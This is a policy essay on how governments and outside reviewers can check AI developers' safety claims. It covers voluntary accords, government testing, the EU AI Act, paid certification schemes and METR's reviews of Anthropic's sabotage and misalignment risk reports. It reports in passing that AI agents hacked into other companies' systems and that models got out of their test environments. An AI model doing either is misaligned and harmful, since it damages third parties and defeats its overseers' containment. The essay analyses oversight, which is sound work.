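David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as an achievement in itself, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Two signatories claimed less. Zuckerberg called it a start and said more would follow, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Huang argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, since companies develop new technology for both.

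There are better arguments for the accord than admiration for the companies. Congress had not agreed on a law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that changes in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles that a House task force had drawn up earlier. Companies can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, while Congress may take years to amend a law. A shared promise may also help a careful company that would otherwise worry about falling behind its rivals if it paid for audits. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

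NPR also quotes critics. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting so much faith in self-policing and said it was crucial that the laboratories' intentions match the public interest. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, said the "only way" to reduce the harm was through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

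Pascal overstates his case, because companies do sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the launch of a new model over safety concerns, though no law required it to. But on the day of the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models broke into outside systems. A government that relies on self-policing has to hope that executives heed the right warnings each time, and may not hear about the ones they ignore.

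### The bill that failed on the same day

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) explains that he asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, according to Warner's office. The Senate never voted on the bill, so its failure does not show how many senators opposed it.

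Other senators had been working on a stronger law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Overriding state laws could leave supervisors with less information, because California already requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. On the morning of the accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between the parties had stalled and that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election.

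The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to do so, but Duball writes that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Codifying the four layers word for word would make it illegal to skip the audit, but the auditor would still report only to the company. The law would also have to require companies to send the results to the government.

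### What government testers find out for themselves

Britain and the United States each have an office that tests advanced models directly. In November 2023, the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute inside its department for science and technology. The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards.

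Developers give the American and British institutes access to their models by agreement, and neither institute began with a law that required it. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

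Testing lets a government learn about a model without relying on the company's account. Its staff choose the questions, watch the answers and record the failures. They can also draw on classified knowledge, since few people outside government know enough about nuclear weapons to recognise which of a model's answers would help someone build a bomb. The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave CAISI a leading part in evaluating advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers.

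The testers still depend on the company to give them the same model that it will sell and enough time to examine it. A developer may also use a more capable model internally for months before it offers one for testing.

A bad test result cannot by itself stop a release. The testers can tell the company, which may fix the problem, and they can warn ministers, who may try to persuade the company to wait. An institute that depends on developers' invitations also has a reason to be tactful, even if its scientists are honest, because a developer it has embarrassed may offer less access next time.

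Suppose an institute tests 100 models and objects to 20 of them, and the developers fix or withhold ten of those and release the other ten unchanged. If the institute keeps its objections private, a citizen who hears that government scientists tested every model can't tell which ten were released despite objections. If it publishes them, a minister can avoid buying those ten. But publication does little for a citizen who fears a terrorist attack, because a terrorist can still use one of the ten unless someone has the power to stop its release.

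When ministers vouch for AI developers, they can easily blur the difference between testing a model and approving it. "Our scientists test the most powerful models" is true, but many listeners will think it means the government has approved those models. They may assume that a model on sale has passed, as a medicine in a pharmacy has.

### The European Union's route

The EU relies more on law than on invitations. Its AI Act covers *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks, and adds duties for developers of models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model could cause such harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must test their models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

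The Act sets out these duties in a few lines, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked independent experts to write a *code of practice* that explains how to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time it puts the model on the market. The code also calls for outside evaluators but makes exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified one.

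Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way. A company that signs can use the code to show that it is complying with the Act, and the Commission will mainly check whether it follows the code. A company that refuses has to prove compliance in other ways and can expect more questions. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A signature on the code therefore tells an outsider slightly more than one on the White House accord, which no company involved declined to sign. But Meta's refusal is weak evidence about the safety of its models, because a careful company could have had the same legal objections.

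Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer, including for refusing access, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

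These powers make a developer's report more believable because a false one can now be expensive, though perhaps not expensive enough to deter a company from hiding a problem. Suppose a company has a turnover of €40 billion, so that the largest fine is €1.2 billion, and the Commission would discover a hidden problem one time in four. The expected fine is at most €300 million, so a company that would gain more than that by staying silent still has a financial reason to. The Commission's power to recall the model strengthens the deterrent considerably, since the company could lose its European sales.

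The EU does not license models in advance, so a developer can put one on sale before any official has read its report. European officials, like American ones, may therefore learn of a danger only after the public has been exposed to it. Unlike American officials, they can then order the company to act.

It is unclear how far these powers reach when a model does damage during testing. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and Mascellino describes incidents of models getting out of their test environments. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that they were running laboratory tests, and the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the model reached someone else's computer. If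 the companies are right, the Act does not cover a stage of development in which models have already done damage.

### When the government is the customer

A government can ask more of a developer than a private buyer can, because it spends more and can write its own conditions. It could refuse to buy from any company that would not open its safety records to official testers. In the United States, however, the best-known conditions have been about politics and control. The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies contract only with developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an executive order to that effect the same month.

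The condition has a reasonable purpose, since citizens would not want a government department to use a chatbot that slants its answers. But a model could meet the condition and still explain how to make a nerve agent. Officials also decide what counts as bias, which gives developers a reason to please whoever holds office.

The dispute between the US defence department and Anthropic in early 2026 was about control over how the department could use Claude. The department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It then wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced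 that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. By law, that label is for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

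Politics aside, the department had an argument that armed forces plan operations around their equipment, and a commander cannot have a supplier deciding which lawful orders the equipment will carry out. But it had not found Claude unsafe, and it had been using the model on classified networks. In Hardin's terms, it trusted Claude to work but did not trust Anthropic to leave the decisions to the military.

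So anyone who took the label "supply-chain risk" for an inspector's finding would have been misled. If anything, the episode suggests that Anthropic meant what it said about the two restrictions, since a company that had adopted them for show would probably have dropped them to keep the contract. But it provides no evidence of how good Anthropic's tests for biological weapons are.

Seven months later the same president signed alongside Amodei and accepted Anthropic's promise to control its own models. The administration had treated the company as a danger when Anthropic's published rating of one of the main risks was "very low". Anthropic had since raised that rating to "low", so better news about safety did not change officials' minds.

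Political donations give citizens another reason to doubt why officials trust AI developers. The Straits Times reports that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, and that AI executives and investors were among its largest individual donors. This does not show that donations led to the accord's gentle terms, and Amodei, whom Basu calls a "MAGA bogeyman", signed the same text as Brockman. But citizens cannot easily tell whether officials trust a company because of its safety record or its political connections, so they have less reason to share that trust.

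Buying from developers can also make a government worse at supervising them. According to NPR, people may soon be able to apply for a first passport entirely through America.gov. Once millions depend on such a service, officials who learn something alarming about the company behind it must choose between closing the service and playing down the news. Departments that keep a second supplier ready, and practise switching to it, can act on the news without closing the service.

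## When do paid certifiers tell the truth?

A government department that cannot inspect an AI developer can ask whether someone else has, and several developers now hold certificates they can show. To certify a company, an inspector checks it against a written standard, and a company that passes may display a mark that outsiders recognise. The company usually chooses the inspector and pays for the certification.

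| Part | What it does when it works | How it can fail when the company chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | States what a company must do or achieve | Certifiers compete for customers by asking for little, or for no more than the law already requires |
| Inspector | Finds out whether the company does it | The inspector passes a bad company to keep its business, or skips the measurements to offer a lower price |
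| Mark | Gives outsiders the result at a glance | Bad companies buy a mark that good companies made respectable |
| Payment | Covers the cost of a proper inspection | The company pays only for a pass, or pays too little for honest work |

A purely selfish inspector will pass a bad company if the value of keeping the client, *V*, is greater than *q* × *D*, where *q* is the chance that somebody discovers the false report and *D* is what discovery would cost the inspector. If the client is worth £200,000, discovery would cost £1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, lying pays, because its expected cost is only £100,000. Honesty pays once the chance of discovery passes 20 per cent. It also pays if somebody else chooses the inspector, because the client then has no business to take away. Many inspectors would be honest anyway, but the calculation shows how strong the pressure on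 them is.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who would visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a fresh licence every two years, they could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

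By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, moved a randomly chosen 233 to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

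- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

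The researchers also sent engineers to some factories under the old system. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 per cent of these factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' false readings tended to fall just under the limit. They placed 73 per cent of the factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory obeying the law.

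The new system cut these false reports by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the drop did not come only from attracting more honest firms. Some lying continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 per cent of factories just under the limit for particles, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' readings.

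About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over smaller violations, so an honest report gave those factories little reason to clean up. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70 per cent of the time. For factories less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

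The four changes came as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee without visiting the plant, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal slower problems, such as engineers starting to collude with the auditors they check.

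They put the cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. Gujarat was persuaded, and in 2015 its regulator introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, also says that factories cut their emissions of air and water pollutants by 28 per cent. The evidence for this in the original article is stronger for water than for air, where the fall was small and could have been chance.

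### A seal that attracted the wrong websites

Gujarat's factories had to be audited, but where certificates are voluntary, companies also decide whether to apply, and those that do may be the ones with the most to hide.

TRUSTe was the best known of several American organisations that sold "trust" seals to websites, and Microsoft and eBay displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than others. He compared TRUSTe's member list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems tested websites for harm. (Edelman sat on its advisory board.) The systems gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed each program a site offered on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware.

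| | Sites | Share that SiteAdvisor judged untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |

One certified company made advertising software that often appeared on people's computers without their consent and was hard to remove. Another certified site sent 485 emails a week, from many different senders, to a test address. The gap between certified and other sites remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses. Most certified sites were still harmless, but by the odds formula, the seal multiplied the odds that a site was trustworthy by about 0.45, so a visitor should have trusted a site slightly less for having it.

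Economists call the mechanism *adverse selection*. An obscure site that plans to sell its visitors' addresses gains more from a seal than a famous, honest shop that customers already trust. An expensive or difficult inspection would keep such sites out, but TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and several of its rules repeated what the law or the credit card companies already required. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. It had withdrawn only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward led it to require any change from a member.

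Edelman argues that sites can keep paying for a worthless seal because some customers are slow to learn that it is worthless and others never do. TRUSTe's first members were respectable, and their reputations made the seal worth buying for other sites. According to SiteAdvisor's later data, none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were.

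TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that on average 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. It also fairly objected to the study's measure, since TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and a site could obey them and still send hundreds of emails. Edelman thought visitors read the seal as a general promise of decent conduct, as most sites surely hoped they would. The 12 per cent refusal rate does not settle the matter either, because it does not show whether the refused sites were the bad ones.

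TRUSTe's defence looked weaker after the FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised yearly re-checks between 2006 and 2013.

A competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. It required a satisfactory record of handling complaints and examined applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, though the numbers are too small to rule out luck. It was also slow, issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can be honest and still go out of business if companies can buy a less demanding seal elsewhere.

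### Inspectors who pay for their mistakes

Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi and killed well over a thousand people. The next year a group of businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which insured boilers against explosion and sent its own inspectors to examine them.

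The boiler's owner paid the premium, so here too the inspected party paid. But if an inspector passed a cracked boiler and it burst, his own employer had to pay the claim. An explosion was almost impossible to conceal, so in the inspector's sum *q* was close to 100 per cent, and *D* was the claim. Hartford became known for spending a large part of its premiums on inspection, which made commercial sense because it had to pay for the explosions it failed to prevent.

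Insurance did not protect everyone, because owners could go without it. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts then made boiler rules compulsory, and in 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that other states gradually wrote into law. Nobody can say exactly how much of the later improvement in safety came from insurers, the law or better steel.

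Fire insurers took a similar approach to electricity. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring of the World's Fair, whose thousands of lamps worried the insurers. The next year he opened a small laboratory with insurers' money. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tested products for the companies that would have to pay for fire damage. Shops and local building inspectors eventually began asking for its mark.

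Within a few decades manufacturers' fees had replaced the insurers' money, so UL has long been paid by the companies it certifies, as TRUSTe was. It has kept a much better reputation, for several likely reasons. Its inspectors visit factories unannounced after a product has passed. It has so many customers that losing one hardly matters, which makes *V* small. Unlike visitors to a website, insurers and building inspectors check for the mark as part of their jobs, and they would notice if certified products kept catching fire. UL's testing business became a listed company in 2024, and its shareholders may be less willing than the fire insurers were to let it refuse customers.

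### Andersen, Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid it $52 million, more than half of it for consulting and other work besides the audit. In late 2001 Enron admitted that accounts Andersen had approved overstated several years' profits by nearly $600 million in total, and in December it went bankrupt.

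Andersen as a firm had more to lose from approving bad accounts than it could gain from Enron's fees. It earned about $9 billion a year worldwide, less than 1 per cent of it from Enron, and its business depended almost entirely on its reputation. But the careers of the partners who worked on Enron depended on that one client. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting standards, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. A reputation worth billions to a firm may therefore not restrain the people who sign its reports.

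Andersen's staff had also destroyed Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work and can fine them. It inspects big audit firms every year and small ones at least every third year. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress declined. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, though independent directors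 now make the choice. The Act made bad audits more likely to be found, but a client is still worth most of what it was to its auditor.

Researchers disagree about how much the board's inspections achieved. In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) used the fact that the new regime reached different companies at different times. They found that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the board's oversight. This suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but it is only indirect evidence that audits improved. Leuz (2015) discloses that he advised the board and that Gipper held a fellowship there.

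*Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* looks more directly at audits. Some foreign governments barred the PCAOB from inspecting their countries' auditors, even those whose clients sold shares in the United States. The auditors it could inspect did higher-quality audits than those it couldn't. But governments that let American inspectors in may differ in other ways from those that don't, so inspections may not explain the whole difference.

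The evidence from the United States is less favourable. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* notes that earlier research generally found little evidence of better audits, and that the profession called the inspections largely ineffective. But the paper itself reports that after the board identified more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm issued more negative reports, including to clients whose accounts did turn out to contain errors. Together, the studies suggest that inspecting auditors helped somewhat, but none shows an effect as large as Gujarat's, where the reform also stopped factories from choosing their auditors.

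Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest and no such board. Before 2008, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated thousands of securities backed by home loans, and the banks that sold the securities chose the agency and paid for the rating. Regulations made many investors rely on ratings, so the agencies had customers whether or not their ratings were accurate. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that this payment arrangement was one cause. At one agency, the staff who monitored old ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the staff who won new business. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the first agency probably had more business at stake. Sincere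 mistakes about house prices also did damage, and changing who paid would not have prevented them.

### What the AI management certificate covers

The certificate that AI companies most often show is ISO/IEC 42001. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and it sets requirements for what ISO calls an "Artificial Intelligence Management System". A certified company has to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document its decisions, monitor results and respond when something goes wrong. Companies hire private certification firms to audit them, and national accreditation bodies vouch for those firms. ISO itself does no inspections, according to the think tank CEPA.

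The standard covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular model is safe. *ISO 42001 requirements explained*, by the German inspection company TÜV NORD, contrasts it with a technical standard for designing AI systems. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A company could therefore set itself a modest test for biological weapons risks, run it on schedule, file the results and keep its certificate. Power's complaint about audits that check an organisation's procedures but not its work applies closely here.

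In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certificate from Schellman Compliance and called it independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework for handling AI risks (Anthropic, 2025). It had held the certificate for well over a year when it disclosed the 133 million contractor exchanges without biological weapons filters. An auditor who samples documents and interviews managers could easily miss a filter that is off for one group of users. But under the standard, a company should also notice such failures and correct them, and Anthropic eventually did.

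Other holders have narrower certificates. Google's covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. IBM's covers the management of its Granite language models. Microsoft's covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to models from OpenAI and others, according to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Amazon's cloud business has one for parts of its AI work.

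It is unclear whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA lists it among the holders, but OpenAI's *Trust Portal* mentions certificates for information security and privacy and none for AI management, and OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI may have obtained the certificate since then, or CEPA may have credited it with Microsoft's. If a specialist in technology policy can be unsure who holds the best-known certificate in AI, an ordinary customer is unlikely to know what it covers.

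CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" and sees value in it for nervous corporate customers. It does have some value, though not much. A company that cannot say who is responsible for its AI risks would probably fail certification, so the certificate helps buyers rule such companies out. But the large developers can all afford consultants and paperwork, so it does little to show which of them are careful.

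### Are insurers willing to bet on AI?

An insurer that covered a developer's accidents would have the same reasons as Hartford to inspect the developer closely. So far, though, insurers have mostly moved toward excluding AI risks from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted a broader exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI. Insurers fear that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims on the same day, whereas boiler explosions are separate accidents.

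Some insurers sell separate insurance for AI. The German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering insurance through the Lloyd's market in London for losses when a chatbot performs worse than expected. These policies cover measurable mistakes by a particular product.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, is trying to do for AI what Merrill did for electricity. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A company submits its agent to an audit and technical tests, and if the agent passes, the company can buy insurance against its failures. AIUC-1 goes further than ISO/IEC 42001 because it tests the product itself. How far to trust the standard depends on who pays the claims. If the organisation that sets the tests bears a good part of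 the losses, it has Hartford's incentives, but if it only collects fees and commissions, it is closer to TRUSTe. The standard is also meant for businesses that sell or use agents, so a pass is little evidence of how a frontier developer handles an unreleased model.

Frontier developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

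A limit of this kind also makes the insurer a weaker inspector. Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage, and a safeguard would cut its yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth $100 million a year to society but only $300,000 to an insurer whose policy stops at $300 million, so the insurer will not insist on it if it costs more than that. Insurers can guard well against the frequent, moderate losses they pay for in full, but they have little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above the policy limit, which fall on everyone else.

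Nuclear power had the same problem. In the 1950s, American insurers would together insure a single reactor for no more than $60 million, far less than the damage an accident could cause. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurance covered, and a government agency licensed the reactors. Insurance helped the industry start, but the public needed another source of assurance that the reactors were safe.

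### What makes a certificate informative?

The cases suggest five conditions, and ISO/IEC 42001 meets few of them for a frontier developer.

| Condition | Where it made a difference | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| A careless company would find it hard to pass | BBBOnLine's sites did better than TRUSTe's | Doubtful, because a company largely chooses its own controls |
| The inspector loses nothing by failing a client | Gujarat's random assignment and central pool | No, the company chooses and pays |
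| Someone independent repeats part of the inspection | The Gujarat engineers' unannounced visits | Partly, since accreditation bodies review the certifiers |
| Someone with power acts on a failure | Only Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up | No, unless customers insist on the certificate |
| Outsiders can see what the inspector examined, and when | TRUSTe's visitors took a privacy seal for a general promise | Partly, as the scope varies between companies |

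A certificate that falls short on one condition can make up for it on another. UL's customers pay it, but surprise visits and expert readers keep it careful. Certifiers tend to fail when several conditions are missing at once, as they were at TRUSTe.

Gujarat's scheme would be hard to copy in AI. A levy on developers could pay for inspections through a central pool, and a public body could assign the inspectors, but only a few companies build frontier models and few organisations have the skill to examine them. Inspectors would know they were hard to replace, so the threat of being struck off for a bad report would be weaker.

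Re-checks also work less well on questions of judgment. Two engineers who put the same probe in the same chimney should get nearly the same number, but two skilled evaluators who study whether a model could help make a biological weapon may honestly disagree. If their pay depended on matching each other, they would learn to give the answer they expected from the other. Paying for accuracy suits questions with a definite answer, such as whether the filters were on for every group of users, whether inspectors tested the model that is on sale, and whether staff ran all the tests they listed. Regular surprise checks of that kind would have had a good chance of finding Anthropic's contractor exchanges before eleven months had passed. No such check exists for the company's "low" rating on misalignment, so a minister deciding whether to believe it needs an evaluator's reasons as well as a mark.

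## What can outside evaluators of AI developers see, and what may they publish?

An evaluator can base its reasons only on what a developer lets it see, and can share them with the public only if the developer lets it publish. In the United States, evaluators have mostly had to negotiate both access and permission to publish. The best-documented case is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's safety claims since October 2025, on terms that changed from one review to the next.

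### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much an outside audit of an AI developer can establish. The audits they propose would use deep access to confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because a model can do damage before its release.

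The scale has four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs. The higher the level, the less the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one AI system, for a limited time | Much of what the company supplies | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The company as a whole, with more confidential material | Some of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
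| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, procedures and risks | Little, though a determined deception might still succeed | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, continuously | Nothing important, because the auditor can rule out any deception that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Anthropic's biological weapons filters are on for every group of users. At AAL-1 the auditor asks and mostly has to accept the answer, which might be honest but wrong. At AAL-2 the auditor can read the settings and question the engineers, which would probably have been enough to find the contractor exchanges. At AAL-3 the auditor would check records of actual exchanges, and staff would not choose which ones. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor also rule out unrecorded exchanges.

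Brundage and colleagues put current practice at the bottom of the scale because evaluators still depend heavily on what companies tell them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. They consider the top two levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know that it had seen every important model and training run, and that nobody had altered the records. Cryptographic proofs such as FlashProve could establish only part of this. Auditors would also need far more skilled staff than they have.

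An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. METR's reviews take much longer. On 5 November 2026, it published its view of the risk from the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The table lists METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, along with a separate study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving. "Sabotage" here means a model acting on its own in ways that help cause a later catastrophe.

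| Published | Subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic could withhold from the public | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, internal documents and interviews with staff | Parts of its own report, and its answers to a METR checklist | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and answers to METR's questions | Parts of its own report | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
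| May 2026 | Automated research (February report) | The report and other confidential material | Some of the evidence behind its report | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment (August report) | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | Any part of METR's review, or all of it | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low |
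| 5 November 2026 | Automated research (August report) | The private report and extensive internal data | Any confidential information in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | Speed of Anthropic's AI research | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Any confidential information in METR's study | Models were probably improving about twice as fast as before |

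METR's reasons often differed from Anthropic's, although it agreed with Anthropic's overall rating all five times, which might suggest leniency. The reasons matter more to a government than the rating.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm the assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and used it to ask whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR could not publish the answers and had to assume that Anthropic had given them in good faith, so a developer determined to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so.

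METR's review changed Anthropic's report before it was published. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's complaints. Counting only the published disagreements will therefore underestimate what a reviewer achieved.

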